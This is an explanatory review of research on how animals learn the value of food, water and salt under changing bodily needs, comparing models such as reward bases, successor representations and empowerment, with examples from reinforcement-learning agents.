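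A preference for options met when hungry can lead a bird to choose a worse one. In *State-dependent learning and suboptimal choice*, Pompilio and Kacelnik kept the delay to food at 10 seconds for the key that starlings met after eating. For the key they met when hungry, the delay was 10, 12.5, 15 or 17.5 seconds, depending on the experiment. The birds accepted some extra delay to get the key they associated with hunger, although the length of the delay affected how strongly they preferred it.

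Pompilio, Kacelnik and a colleague found the same bias in desert locusts in 2006. The locusts ate one food when they were short of energy and another when they were well fed, then chose between them. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* reports that they preferred the food they had eaten when hungrier, whether or not they were hungry during the test. Insects and birds are distantly related, so the bias may be a common solution to problems of choosing food, though both could also have inherited it from a distant ancestor.

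Kacelnik, Vasconcelos and Monteiro review similar results in pigeons and fish in *Testing cognitive models of decision-making* (2022). They argue that animals assign a value to an option when they learn about it and later compare these stored values, so their hunger at the moment of choice makes no difference. Hard work can have a similar effect to hunger. Starlings preferred signals for food that had previously taken more flights to reach, even when they no longer had to fly. Longer waits alone did not produce this preference.

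This can be reconciled with Cone and colleagues' finding that a rat's response to a cue changes with its current need, because van Swieten and Bogacz's model multiplies every food's value by the same need. If one key has a stored value of 0.2 and the other 0.1, a need of 2 turns them into 0.4 and 0.2, while a need of 0.2 turns them into 0.04 and 0.02. The hungry bird should respond more vigorously, but both birds should prefer the same key.

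The model also explains why the stored values differ in the first place. In its fuller version, the benefit of eating an amount r is

U = mr − r²/2

The first term is the food's benefit, which increases with need. The second is a penalty that accounts for overshooting the setpoint. Together, the terms give half the reward from the squared drive. The model learns the two terms separately, using one group of neurons that promotes an action and another that holds it back.

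Suppose r is 0.2. The food is worth 0.4 − 0.02 = 0.38 to a hungry animal with a need of 2, and 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.02 to a nearly full animal with a need of 0.2. If the animal meets each food at only one level of need, it can't tell how much each term contributes. If both estimates start at zero and can't go below it, the animal attributes everything to the first term. It then stores 0.38/2 = 0.19 for the food it ate when hungry and 0.02/0.2 = 0.10 for the food it ate when nearly full. The correct figure for both is 0.2.

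In this example, the animal stores almost the right value for the food it met when hungry, and the bias comes mainly from undervaluing the other food. The difference would be even larger early in training, because the nearly full animal again learns a hundred times more slowly. When van Swieten and Bogacz simulated the fish experiment, their model also preferred the option it had learned about when hungry, regardless of its need during the test.

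Marsh and colleagues suggest that the birds may instead have attached value to the improvement in their condition when the food arrived, without separating benefits from costs. Kacelnik and colleagues think the bias probably serves animals well in nature, where a source that provides food in hard times is often worth remembering. It misleads the birds in the laboratory because the experimenter decides how hungry a bird is when it finds each key, so its hunger doesn't depend on the quality of the source.

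An animal could avoid the bias by storing a separate value for each level of hunger, but it would then have fewer trials for each. For example, 250 pellets a day spread over ten levels leave 25 per level. In van Swieten and Bogacz's simulations, a learner that stored separate values needed many more trials than one given the effect of need on value in advance, and it was slower with ten levels of hunger than with four. The model with separate benefits and costs can instead learn both correctly if it is trained on the same food at different levels of need. This may explain why Chen and colleagues' mice stopped overeating an unfamiliar food after one night of unlimited access to it.

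## Learning while sated, and acting when the need returns

A full rat gets little or no reward from food, but it still moves around and may pass places where it could eat later. If it can learn the way to them without a reward, it will know where to go when it is hungry again. Psychologists argued for decades about whether animals learn this way. On one view, which *Goals and Habits in the Brain* compares to a telephone switchboard, learning only strengthens connections between what an animal senses and what it does. Edward Tolman thought that rats learn a map of a maze, which they can use later for whatever they need.

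### Mazes without food

*Introduction and Removal of Reward, and Maze Performance in Rats* (Tolman and Honzik, 1930) compared three groups of hungry rats. One group always found food at the end of the maze and got steadily faster. Another never found any and improved only a little. The third found none until day 11. According to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, each rat ran once a day, and by day 12 the third group did as well as the rats that had found food every day. In what psychologists call latent learning, these rats had apparently been learning the maze all along but had no reason to hurry through it.

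The experiment shows that rats can learn without a food reward, but they were hungry throughout, so it doesn't show that they can learn while sated. *Tell me why*, a review of research on memory, also points out that the rats got out of the maze when they reached the end, which may have been a small reward.

An experiment by Karn and Munn, described in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026), helps to separate these possibilities. The experimenters let some rats explore an empty maze and took them out when they reached the place where food would later be. They let others explore for the same length of time, then took them out from wherever they happened to be. Once food was added, the first group learned fastest, possibly because leaving the maze had rewarded them for reaching the right place.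 But the second group still learned faster than rats that had not explored at all, even though leaving the maze had not rewarded them for reaching any particular place.

In 1946, Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt published an experiment in which rats that were thirsty but not hungry explored a Y-shaped maze. One arm led to water. The other contained food for some rats and was empty for others. Spence and Lippitt then gave the rats plenty of water but made them hungry. The rats that had come across food still went to the water side at first, and they learned to go to the food no faster than the rats that had found that arm empty.

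Spence and Lippitt trained rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty. The rats ran because they could rejoin other rats in a cage afterwards. When the experimenters later made some of them hungry and others thirsty, the rats chose the appropriate side more often than chance on their first attempt. Other researchers later got mixed results, and rats failed more often if they had a strong need for something else during training. Tolman suggested that a strong need narrows what an animal learns. If so, a sated animal may be better able than a thirsty one to learn where food is.

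This seems to conflict with the finding that fruit flies formed no lasting memory of a smell paired with sugar when they were full. The flies had only a few minutes of training, whereas the rats visited the food repeatedly. Perhaps satiation slows learning about food without preventing it.

### Passing a rare reward back to earlier events

An animal can also learn from conditioned reinforcers, such as the click of a food dispenser, when it isn't eating. This matters because, as *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* points out, food and water are usually sparse in nature and always come after the actions that obtain them.

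Suppose a path leads to a lever, the lever produces a click, and the click precedes a pellet worth 1. All values start at 0, the discount factor is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.5. If the rat updates each value as it moves on to the next event, the values after each run are:

| Run | Path | Lever | Click |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
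| 5 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Eventually | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

On the first run, only the click gains value. On the second run, the click's value of 0.5 produces a prediction error of 0.45 at the lever. The path gains no value until the third run. With this rule, the first event in a chain of ten would have no value until the tenth pellet.

Memory can speed this up. The simulated agents of Menezes and colleagues store their experiences and replay them later to update their estimates. If the rat replays its first run in reverse order, the click's value rises to 0.75, the lever's to 0.34 and the path's to 0.15, so a single pellet is enough to give the path some value. Replay needs no new food, so an animal could do it when full.

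A new event can also gain value without food. If the rat finds a tunnel that leads to the path, the prediction error at the tunnel is 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* describes the equivalent in animals, second-order conditioning, in which a cue that comes before an already conditioned cue starts to produce the same response.

But this depends on the path still having value for a full rat. In Cone and colleagues' salt experiments, a cue for salt produced a strong dopamine response only when the rats were short of sodium. If being full reduces the path's value to a tenth, the error at the tunnel is only 0.07. Conditioned reinforcers therefore handle delay better than satiation.

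### Acting before the need arises

People sometimes drink less to avoid needing a toilet later. Steven Byrnes argues in *Re SMTM* that this is a problem for the theory that each bodily need directly influences the choice of actions, in proportion to how far it is from being met. An empty bladder would have no influence, so it couldn't discourage anyone from drinking. Byrnes proposes instead that needs contribute to reward, which trains the system that chooses actions. A person can then learn that drinking now leads to discomfort later.

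Suppose someone is about to board a coach, and a drink would relieve a slight thirst for a reward of 1. Two hours later it would make their bladder uncomfortable, for a reward of −9, and an hour after that they could use a toilet, for a reward of 9. With a discount factor of 0.9 for every ten minutes, the drink is worth

1 − 9 × 0.9¹² + 9 × 0.9¹⁸ = 1 − 2.54 + 1.35 = −0.19

The traveller should skip the drink. If they were thirstier, so that the immediate relief was worth 2, they should have it. At home, where they could use a toilet within ten minutes of needing one, even the slight thirst would justify the drink, because the total would be about 0.75.

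The calculation requires an estimate of how bad the discomfort will be, but no discomfort at the moment of choice. Most people have had a full bladder before, and the rats that learned to warm themselves before an injection of ethanol had eight days of practice. An animal facing a need for the first time has no such experience on which to base an estimate.

### The salt experiment

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, put rats in this position. A metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and then a tube delivered water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A second lever signalled sugar solution, and a third was followed by neither solution. Pressing a lever had no effect. After at least 50 pairings of each lever with its solution, the rats nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt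 lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

The researchers then injected the rats with two drugs that mimic a severe shortage of sodium, a state the rats had never experienced. The next day, the researchers presented the levers without any solution. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it. Their response to the sugar lever hardly changed, and they still ignored the lever that signalled nothing, so the drugs had not made all levers attractive.

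Later that day, the rats tasted the salt again and now reacted as though they liked it. Tasting it did not make the lever more attractive, which suggests that the lever had been fully attractive from the start. Once the rats' sodium had recovered, the lever lost much of its appeal, although they had not tasted the strong solution since. This behavioural experiment used only 12 rats, but nearly all of them showed the change.

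A learner with one value for each cue could not do this. If it had learned a value of −2 for the lever, that value would stay at −2 until the salt tasted good. Robinson and Berridge therefore use a model from Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, in which the body's current state changes a cue's value at the moment the animal meets it:

V = r + log κ + γV(next)

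Here r is the learned reward and κ represents the current state. Normally κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the reward is unchanged. If r is −2 and a shortage of sodium raises κ to 20, r + log κ is about 1. Multiplying −2 by a positive number could not make it positive. The formula alone doesn't explain why the shortage makes the salt lever attractive but not the others. The rat must also remember that this lever predicts a salty taste, and Robinson and Berridge argue that it does.

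Salt may be a special case. Verharen and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, no other food can be either a punishment or a reward depending on the body's state. An innate link between sodium shortage and the taste of salt would be useful, since a severe shortage can kill. But such a link wouldn't imply that hungry or thirsty animals can revalue everything they have learned.

### When an animal has to taste the food first

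*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (Byrnes, 2024) describes an experiment in which Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected both devices. The rats pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain, although sugar water would have relieved their thirst.

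Other rats first received sugar water and pellets while thirsty, without a lever or chain, and then had the same training while hungry. When they were thirsty again, they pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain. They seem to have needed to learn from experience that sugar water is especially good when they are thirsty, which is known as incentive learning.

Byrnes suggests that timing may explain the difference from the salt experiment. The salt arrived as soon as the lever withdrew, whereas the rats that pressed for sugar water then had to walk to a dispenser and open a flap. Balleine noticed in 1992 that rats that had trained while hungry and were now full kept pressing the lever but rarely opened the flap. Rats that had trained while full and were now hungry pressed slowly but often opened the flap. Their current hunger affected the last step before the food but not the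 earlier one. The flap may have smelled of food, which could explain this result, but a more careful study in 1995 also found that incentive learning mattered more for distant outcomes than for almost immediate ones.

Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and vomited that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and set out to find more watermelon. He felt nauseous only when he got close to the stalls, and he gagged when he put the fruit in his mouth.

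Earlier experience can be hard to rule out. Shipley and Colwill found in 1996 that thirsty rats immediately pressed more for sugar water, even though they had not tasted it while thirsty. They had used a weaker solution than Dickinson and Balleine had, and Dickinson and Balleine got the same result when they diluted theirs. They attribute this to weak sugar water tasting much like plain water, which the rats had often drunk while thirsty.

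Even with salt, a change in behaviour doesn't always mean that the animal has chosen an action for its outcome. In a 1983 experiment, which Byrnes describes in simplified form, Dickinson and Nicholas trained rats in a cage with salt water behind one door and plain water behind another. For some rats, pressing a lever opened the salt door, and the other door sometimes opened by itself. For the rest, the lever opened the door to plain water. When the researchers made the rats short of sodium, both groups pressed equally often. Rats that had tasted more salt in training pressed more, whether or not pressing had produced the salt. The cage itself seems to have made them expect salt, and they pressed the lever out of excitement.

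### Treating the need as part of the situation

Keramati and Gutkin's learner accounts for its changing needs by treating them as part of its situation. In the comments on *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, Byrnes compares this to playing slot machines whose odds change, with hunger and thirst acting as a light that indicates the current odds. The player can learn what to do for each colour of the light, but without it would have to discover each change by losing.

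This explains incentive learning well. A rat that has never had sugar water while thirsty has not learned a value for that combination, just as a player who has never seen the light turn blue doesn't know which machine to use when it does. It also explains why a person can learn to drink less before a journey. The value they learn for drinking with an empty bladder includes what usually happens later.

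Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, object that this slows learning and multiplies the situations the learner must learn about. They add that the learner may have to experience an outcome in a new state before it knows what the outcome is worth, yet the rats approached the salt lever without that experience.

The last objection is weaker if the learner can generalise. Byrnes points out that the rats may sometimes have been slightly short of sodium, and some of their food may have been slightly salty. They could then have learned that salt is better when sodium is low, and applied this to a stronger taste and a greater shortage. Byrnes thinks this is possible but not the most likely explanation.

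### Planning with a learned model

An animal could instead learn which events lead to which, and work out their values when it needs them. A rat that knows the lever leads to a salty taste could work out how good that taste would be now. This is called model-based learning, or planning with a learned model, and it fits Tolman's idea of a map.

The plan still needs a value for the outcome. If the rat relies on its memory of how unpleasant the salt was, it will avoid the lever, because the salt was disgusting every time. If it remembers only the taste, and an innate circuit assigns that taste a value based on the body's current state, it will approach the lever. Planning can therefore explain either the salt experiment or incentive learning, depending on where the value comes from.

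Dickinson and Balleine's results give some support to the idea that the rats planned. The rats learned that sugar water was good for thirst before they had seen the lever. Later, while hungry, they learned that the lever gave sugar water. To choose the lever when they were thirsty, they had to combine two things they had learned at different times and in different states.

The successor representation needs less computation. The learner stores how often it expects to visit each place from every other place, with later visits discounted, and multiplies these figures by the current reward at each place to get a value. It can build this table without any reward, which makes it a natural model of latent learning. But the table depends on how the learner behaved while building it. In simulations by Menezes and colleagues, agents whose unrewarded exploration ended at the future goal later learned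 to reach it faster than agents that had explored at random or towards the wrong place. Where an animal goes while sated, including out of curiosity, may therefore affect what knowledge it can use when hungry.

### A separate value for each need

Millidge and colleagues propose that the brain splits reward into components, called reward bases, such as food, water and salt. Each component has a weight, m, that reflects the current need for it. The total reward is

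r = m₁r₁ + m₂r₂ + …

The animal learns a separate value for each component, using that component's own prediction error:

δᵢ = rᵢ + γVᵢ(next) − Vᵢ

It then combines these values using its current needs:

V = m₁V₁ + m₂V₂ + …

If the policy and the weights stay fixed, this total equals the value the animal would have learned from the combined reward, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. When its needs change, the animal can recalculate the total without relearning anything.

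Suppose a rat has learned the food and water values of two paths. In the table, its main need has a weight of 1 and its other need 0.2.

| Path | Food value | Water value | Total when hungry | Total when thirsty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| Right | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.38 | 0.94 |

The hungry rat goes left and the thirsty rat goes right, even if the thirsty rat has never been thirsty before. The salt experiment works the same way. If the lever's salt value is 0.9 and a rat with more than enough sodium has a weight of −1 for salt, the lever is worth −0.9. When a sodium shortage raises the weight to 2, the lever is immediately worth 1.8.

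The reward bases model needs less memory than a successor representation. In a simulated room with 36 squares and three kinds of object, it stores 36 × 3 = 108 values, while a successor representation stores 36 × 36 = 1,296. But the successor representation can handle any new reward, while the reward bases model can handle only new mixtures of rewards for which the animal already has components.

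### Where re-weighting falls short

The values are correct only for the policy under which the animal learned them, and the best policy may change with the weights. Suppose a rat at a junction can drink 0.5 units of water from a dripping pipe or go into a room with two doors. One door leads to a unit of food and the other to a unit of water. A rat that has always been hungry takes the food door every time, so it has learned a water value of 0 for the room. When it becomes thirsty, it chooses the pipe. If it went into the room and took the water door, it would get a unit of water one step later, worth 0.9.

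Random exploration doesn't fix this. If the rat had chosen each door half the time, the room's water value would be 0.5, which is worth 0.45 at the junction, still less than the pipe's value. Learning the best value for each need doesn't work either. The room would be worth 1 for food and 1 for water, so a rat that was both hungry and thirsty would expect 2 from it, although it can take only one door. In simulations by Millidge and colleagues, agents with reward bases adapted quickly when a different object became valuable, but they still needed some retraining.

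The model also has difficulty with anticipation because it uses the animal's current needs. Re-weighting can explain how rats respond to a need they have never had, but not how people act to avoid a future need. A traveller with an empty bladder gives bladder discomfort a weight of 0, so in the model they have the drink despite the discomfort it will cause later. Similarly, a full rat gives food a weight of 0 and has no reason to prepare for its next meal. To act in advance, the animal would also have to predict its future weights.

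In the basic version, a full rat learns about food as fast as a hungry one, because its needs affect only how it combines the values it has learned. This would be ideal for learning while sated, but it conflicts with Cone and colleagues' finding that rats with enough sodium acquired no dopamine response to a cue for salt. Millidge and colleagues therefore adopt van Swieten and Bogacz's idea that learning also slows when the need is small. That makes the salt experiment harder to explain. With van Swieten and Bogacz's settings, a rat trained while nearly balanced would, after 50 pairings, be less than a fifth as attracted to the salt cue as a rat trained while depleted. Yet the real rats, which also had enough sodium during training, jumped on the lever and gnawed it.

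Evidence from neurons is limited but encouraging. Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings of 19 dopamine neurons from one monkey that was expecting either juice or banana. In seven of them, the response depended on the type of reward as well as how much the monkey valued it. Most seemed to carry a mixture of the two prediction errors rather than just one, but a simulated network could learn separate values from such mixtures.

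### Millidge and Byrnes on the salt rats

Beren Millidge and Byrnes discussed the salt result in the comments on *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, in which Millidge also suggests that similar re-weighting could make artificial agents easier to control. When a reader attributed the rats' behaviour to imagining how the salt would feel, Millidge disagreed, arguing that such a basic response probably doesn't need planning and that insects adjust their behaviour to their needs without a cortex, the part of the mammalian brain he associates with planning. Millidge also takes the salt result to show that the brain does more than learn a separate policy for each state of the body, because the rats had never been short of salt before.

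Byrnes thinks that needs serve as inputs to an ordinary learning system, which explains incentive learning, but that the salt rats relied on a different mechanism. In this account, the brain also has many small predictors, each of which learns to anticipate one bodily event, such as a salty taste. Innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem combine these predictions with the body's current needs. A rat that is short of sodium and expects salt therefore finds the lever attractive without first learning that salt is now good.

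Byrnes describes these predictors as roughly similar to reward bases. In both accounts, the rat predicts salt separately from overall value, and its current need determines whether salt is good. Neither account requires the cortex to plan a route to the salt, so the evidence from insects doesn't favour one over the other.

Reward bases and Byrnes's account differ on how far ahead the separate predictions reach. In the basic version of reward bases, every component has the same discount factor. At 0.9 per second, sugar water five seconds away keeps 59% of its value, so Dickinson and Balleine's thirsty rats should have preferred the lever immediately. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Byrnes proposes that predictions of bodily events fade much faster than overall value does. At 0.5 per second, only 3% would remain, which fits the rats that changed their response to the flap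 but not to the lever. In a January 2026 update, Byrnes accepted that some of these predictions may reach further in people, since just thinking about a food that once made them ill can make them feel sick.

Millidge and colleagues allow that each component could have its own discount factor, which would bring the accounts closer together. The main difference would then be that Byrnes's learner also has an overall value that takes needs as an input and covers rewards further in the future. This value could let it learn to skip a drink before a long journey.

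Repeating the salt experiment with a gap of several seconds between the lever and the salt could help show how far ahead the separate predictions extend. If they fade quickly, rats short of sodium should show little interest in the lever. But such gaps also weaken learning in general, so this lack of interest would support Byrnes only if the rats had still learned to avoid the lever before the injection.

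## Curiosity, control and other signals that do not come from bodily needs

A laboratory rat needs about 250 food pellets a day. If it is awake for twelve hours and acts once a second, about one in 173 of its actions earns a pellet. The pessimist concludes from this that hunger can't explain much learning, and that an open-ended reward must explain most of it.

This doesn't follow from the numbers alone, because rats can learn their way around a maze without finding food in it. But that ability doesn't explain why a rat explores a maze at all. An open-ended reward would explain it, so the pessimist needs evidence that animals work for something other than relieving a need.

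### Work without food

In 1950, the psychologist Harry Harlow reported that rhesus monkeys learned to take apart mechanical puzzles made of pins, hooks and hasps without being given food. *Stimulation Drives*, an encyclopedia article, describes monkeys that kept handling such devices throughout a ten-hour session. In another experiment, monkeys faced a board with pairs of red and green screws, of which only the red ones came out. Within a few sessions they were reaching for the red screws and mostly ignoring the green ones, though their only reward was a few seconds with a screw. Rats crossed an electrified grid to reach compartments they could explore.

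The monkeys kept handling things although no food followed, much as rats kept their taste for saccharin. This counts against an explanation Hull could have offered, that handling had become a conditioned reinforcer because monkeys also handle their food. The behavior of infant monkeys counts against it too. They handle objects within days of birth, and by two or three months, when milk is still most of their diet, they learn simple problems for the chance to handle something.

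Deci and Ryan (2000) say that psychologists came to recognise intrinsic motivation, the tendency to do something for its own sake, partly because drive theorists had failed to explain exploration and play. White (1959), in *Motivation reconsidered*, proposed that animals have an urge to affect their surroundings, which he called effectance. It is weaker than strong hunger but is active between one bodily need and the next, when hunger provides little to learn from. Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci (2019) trace the idea back to Robert Woodworth, who took the word "drive" from mechanics and wrote in 1918 about the pleasure of being a cause.

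### Rewards for surprise and for learning

One way to define curiosity is as a reward for surprise:

r = −log₂ p

Here p is the probability the learner assigned to what happened next. An event it was sure of gives 0 bits, a fair coin flip gives 1 bit, and an event with a one-in-eight chance gives 3 bits.

Some evidence suggests that brains treat information as a reward. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which monkeys gave up some of their reward to learn an outcome early, although they could not change it. The monkeys' dopamine neurons responded to the informative cue as they would to juice. In mice exploring an empty arena, dopamine rose spontaneously during some movements, and the mice then repeated those movements more often.

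In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues trained artificial agents in 54 simulated environments, most of them Atari video games, with surprise as the only reward. Many agents learned to score well, although they were never rewarded for the score. Dying sent an agent back to an opening scene it already knew, so agents that sought surprise also learned to stay alive. This is strong evidence that agents can learn a lot from an open-ended signal, though the agents were helped by the fact that people design games so that a good player keeps seeing new things.

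Burda and colleagues also put a television in a simulated maze and let the agent change the channel, which brought up a random picture. Agents then took much longer to learn the way to the goal, because the television kept surprising them. Random pictures stay unpredictable however long the agent watches, so it keeps receiving the reward for surprise without learning anything.

A second definition avoids this by rewarding learning progress, the fall in the learner's average surprise:

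r = surprise before − surprise after

Suppose a toy has eight lights, and its button always turns on the same one. A learner that considers all eight equally likely starts with a surprise of 3 bits. If surprise falls to 1 bit after the first press, to 0.2 after the second and then to 0, the rewards are 2, 0.8 and 0.2. For a fair coin, surprise stays at 1 bit, so the reward is 0. In practice, the learner has to estimate its progress from a limited number of events, so it can mistake a lucky run of guesses for progress.

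This formula has the same form as the drive-reduction reward, with ignorance in place of hunger. The rewards from the toy add up to 3 bits, the learner's starting surprise, just as the rewards from a meal add up to the starting drive. The formula also has the same loophole, because a learner that counts its gains but not its losses could forget the toy and learn it again for another 3 bits.

### Control over what happens next

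Empowerment is a measure of how much an agent's actions can affect its future. Alexander Klyubin and colleagues defined it in 2005 as a channel capacity, the largest amount of information that a sequence of actions can carry into what the agent later senses. Later versions use the state of the world instead:

E = max I(A; S′)

I is the mutual information between the actions A and the later state S′, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. If nothing happens by chance, E is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach.

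Suppose an agent on a grid can move one cell up, down, left or right, or stay where it is.

| Position | Cells within one step | Cells within two steps | Empowerment over two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of a large room | 5 | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Beside a wall | 4 | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| In a corner | 3 | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| End of a narrow corridor | 2 | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Dead or unable to move | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |

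An agent that maximizes empowerment over two steps will leave the corner for the middle of the room. Over a longer horizon, it has a reason to pick up the key to a second room of the same size, because access to that room doubles the number of cells it can reach and adds one bit of empowerment. Each further doubling adds only one more bit, so empowerment has diminishing returns, but it has no upper limit if the world is large enough.

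Random noise adds nothing to empowerment because the agent's choices don't affect it. But if the agent can choose among 100 channels, each with its own fixed picture, a television remote gives it 6.6 bits of empowerment, far more than it has in the middle of the room. A mirror has a similar effect when empowerment measures control over what the agent sees. Measuring control over the state of the world rules out the mirror but not the television, because the channel is part of that state.

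Channel capacity also counts what an agent's actions could do, even if the agent doesn't know which actions to take. For example, some string of characters typed on an ordinary keyboard would transfer billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, so by this measure anyone with a keyboard and enough time already controls that money.

### Rats that press for brain stimulation

Electrical stimulation of the brain is the clearest case of a reward that does not satiate. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes rats that could step on a pedal to send a brief current into their brains. When the pedal did nothing, rats pressed it about 25 times in the first hour and then five times an hour or less. With an electrode at the back of the hypothalamus, they often pressed it 5,000 times an hour. One rat with an electrode further forward pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept,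 and started again.

Well-fed rats endured more painful foot shocks for this stimulation than rats that had gone a day without food endured for food. Olds took the results as evidence against drive reduction, because the reward added stimulation to the brain. Some sites did show satiation. One rat with an electrode in the forebrain pressed about 1,000 times whether it had one hour a day or all 24.

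In *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) gave rats one hour a day in which they could press one lever for food and another for brain stimulation. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of the hour on stimulation that they ate too little to stay alive.

The outcome depends on how strong the constant reward is. With the squared drive, a one-unit bite at a deficit of x brings a reward of 2x − 1. An animal that compares only immediate rewards, and gets 5 for each step of some other activity, will eat when its deficit is above 3 and do the other activity when it is below. But if the other activity brings 12 and the animal dies at a deficit of 6, where a bite brings 11, it will never eat. An open-ended reward is therefore compatible with hunger as long as the reward for eating can exceed it before the animal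 dies.

In a maze, rats that ran for brain stimulation learned almost as fast as rats that ran for food. The stimulation group's first run of the day took more than 100 seconds on the first day and 12 seconds on the fourth. A reward that never fades allows many more trials, but a rat has little left to learn about a pedal after pressing it 5,000 times.

### Cannell and Byrnes on human learning

In the essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Jacob Cannell argues that empowerment drives most human learning, with curiosity as a means to it. Evolution favours people who have children, but a newborn is about 100 billion neural clock cycles away from having any. That is much too far ahead to plan for, so the brain needed a nearer goal. Empowerment means having more options, which helps with almost any distant goal. Money, knowledge and status all provide options, so a brain that sought empowerment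 would learn to want all three without a separate drive for each. Cannell makes exceptions for sexual attraction and for the love and empathy that hold families together.

Steven Byrnes agrees that evolution needed nearer goals but thinks it supplied many of them, including a fear of heights, a liking for sweetness, and urges to grasp, to stand and to gain status. Each one tends to preserve or increase a person's options, so together they resemble a single drive for empowerment. Options are useful, but that doesn't show that the brain rewards them directly. People like money, for instance, because they have learned what it buys.

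Byrnes also doubts that an animal can work out what is empowering. Carrying lock picks might give someone more options in a city, but on a remote mountain they are extra weight, and if the police search the person, they could lead to an arrest. Whether the lock picks are empowering depends on where the person will be that afternoon, and a newborn knows far less about its future than that person does. Cannell replies that an estimate of empowerment only has to reflect what the learner knows at the time. A newborn's estimate would be about controlling its flailing limbs and its voice.

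Cannell cites simulated agents that learned to run, open doors and play games using approximations of empowerment, but concedes that their worlds were simple and that designers often told them in advance what each action would do. A baby has to find this out, so Cannell thinks curiosity comes first and control later.

Newborn bats flap their arms constantly and newborn humans don't, although flapping is of no immediate use to either. Byrnes infers that each species has innate urges to practise its own movements. Cannell thinks the difference comes from their bodies, and that the same general learner would flap in a bat's body and kick in a baby's. Someone could test this by training the same learner in simulations of both bodies.

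The case for specific drives is strongest for dangers. A young mouse runs from an approaching bird the first time it sees one, and it could hardly learn this by trial and error, because the first error might kill it. Cannell accepts that the response is innate, but considers it built-in knowledge of what to do rather than a reward. Byrnes extends the argument to habitats. An animal in the wrong place may get no warning before it freezes or drowns, so an innate liking for certain kinds of scenery would teach it where to live much faster than the outcomes could. The brain could compute this liking from very simple features of what the animal sees. The liking is a form of reward shaping, but it is crude and can mislead, as when an animal likes a scene that is only a picture.

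They also disagree about play. A kitten's play-fighting may not benefit it until it is an adult, so it can't have learned from experience that play is worthwhile. Cannell responds that empowerment exists to deal with distant benefits, and describes a pet cat that learned to escape from a dog because being pinned down left it with no options. This explains the way the cat plays better than it explains why the cat plays instead of resting. Rats without a cortex still play with each other, which supports the view that the urge to play is innate.

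Byrnes and Cannell disagree less than they first appear to. Cannell thought Byrnes's suggestion that a full description of the human reward function might take thousands of lines of code sounded reasonable. The evidence favours Byrnes on how young animals start to move, flee and play. It bears much less on how an adult learns chess or law, where a general interest in learning or control might matter more. Neither position gives hunger and thirst the main role. A fear of heights doesn't satiate, so even if Byrnes is right, the pessimist is right that satiating needs teach only part of what an animal learns.

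### Does curiosity satiate?

*Stimulation Drives* reports that a rat investigates a new object eagerly, but its interest drops sharply within a few minutes. Another new object revives that interest at once, and chimpanzees behave in much the same way. Curiosity about any one thing therefore satiates faster than hunger does. A reward for learning progress would produce this pattern, because the animal soon has nothing left to learn about a simple object.

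It is harder to tell whether an animal can have enough of novelty in general. Experimenters kept monkeys in a plain, lit box for two, four or eight hours, then let them push open a small door to look at other monkeys. The longer they had been in the box, the more often they opened the door. Monkeys in the dark also pressed a lever for flashes of light more often after longer confinement, and slowed down during a session. Rats that controlled the lamp in their cage gave themselves a nearly constant amount of light each day. These animals seem to need stimulation more the longer they go without it, and to have something like a setpoint for it.

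Curiosity may be the wrong name for this need. *Stimulation Drives* favours a drive for stimulation and change, with learning as a side effect. Light is also an unusual reward because a rat can have too much of it. A preferred amount of light doesn't imply a preferred amount of novelty.

Moreno-Bote and colleagues argue the opposite, that hunger and thirst are temporary while the motivation to explore persists. They cite rats that preferred exploring mazes to staying in a home cage with free food. But this shows only that the rats had not yet tired of mazes. A better experiment would give rats an unlimited supply of new objects and test whether their exploration levels off at some number of hours a day, after allowing for fatigue.

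They also argue that maximizing an ordinary reward makes behaviour repetitive. A simulated four-legged "ant" rewarded for moving right learned only to run right, while another, rewarded for the variety of its actions and of the states it reached, learned to walk, jump, turn and spin. But the first ant had only one reward, and it never satiated. An agent with several needs that return at different times would have to keep switching between activities, so the example is a better argument against a single fixed, open-ended goal than against bodily drives.

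### Which reward best serves survival?

Evolution can make anything that helps an animal survive and reproduce rewarding, including both meeting bodily needs and satisfying curiosity. In 2009, Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto simulated this by placing learning agents in small grid worlds, trying many reward functions, and keeping the ones whose agents did best over a lifetime.

In one world, an agent could eat at one corner and drink at another, but eating worked only if it wasn't thirsty. An agent's score depended only on how much of its life it spent not hungry. The best reward functions still gave some reward for not being thirsty, because an agent that learned to deal with thirst was able to eat.

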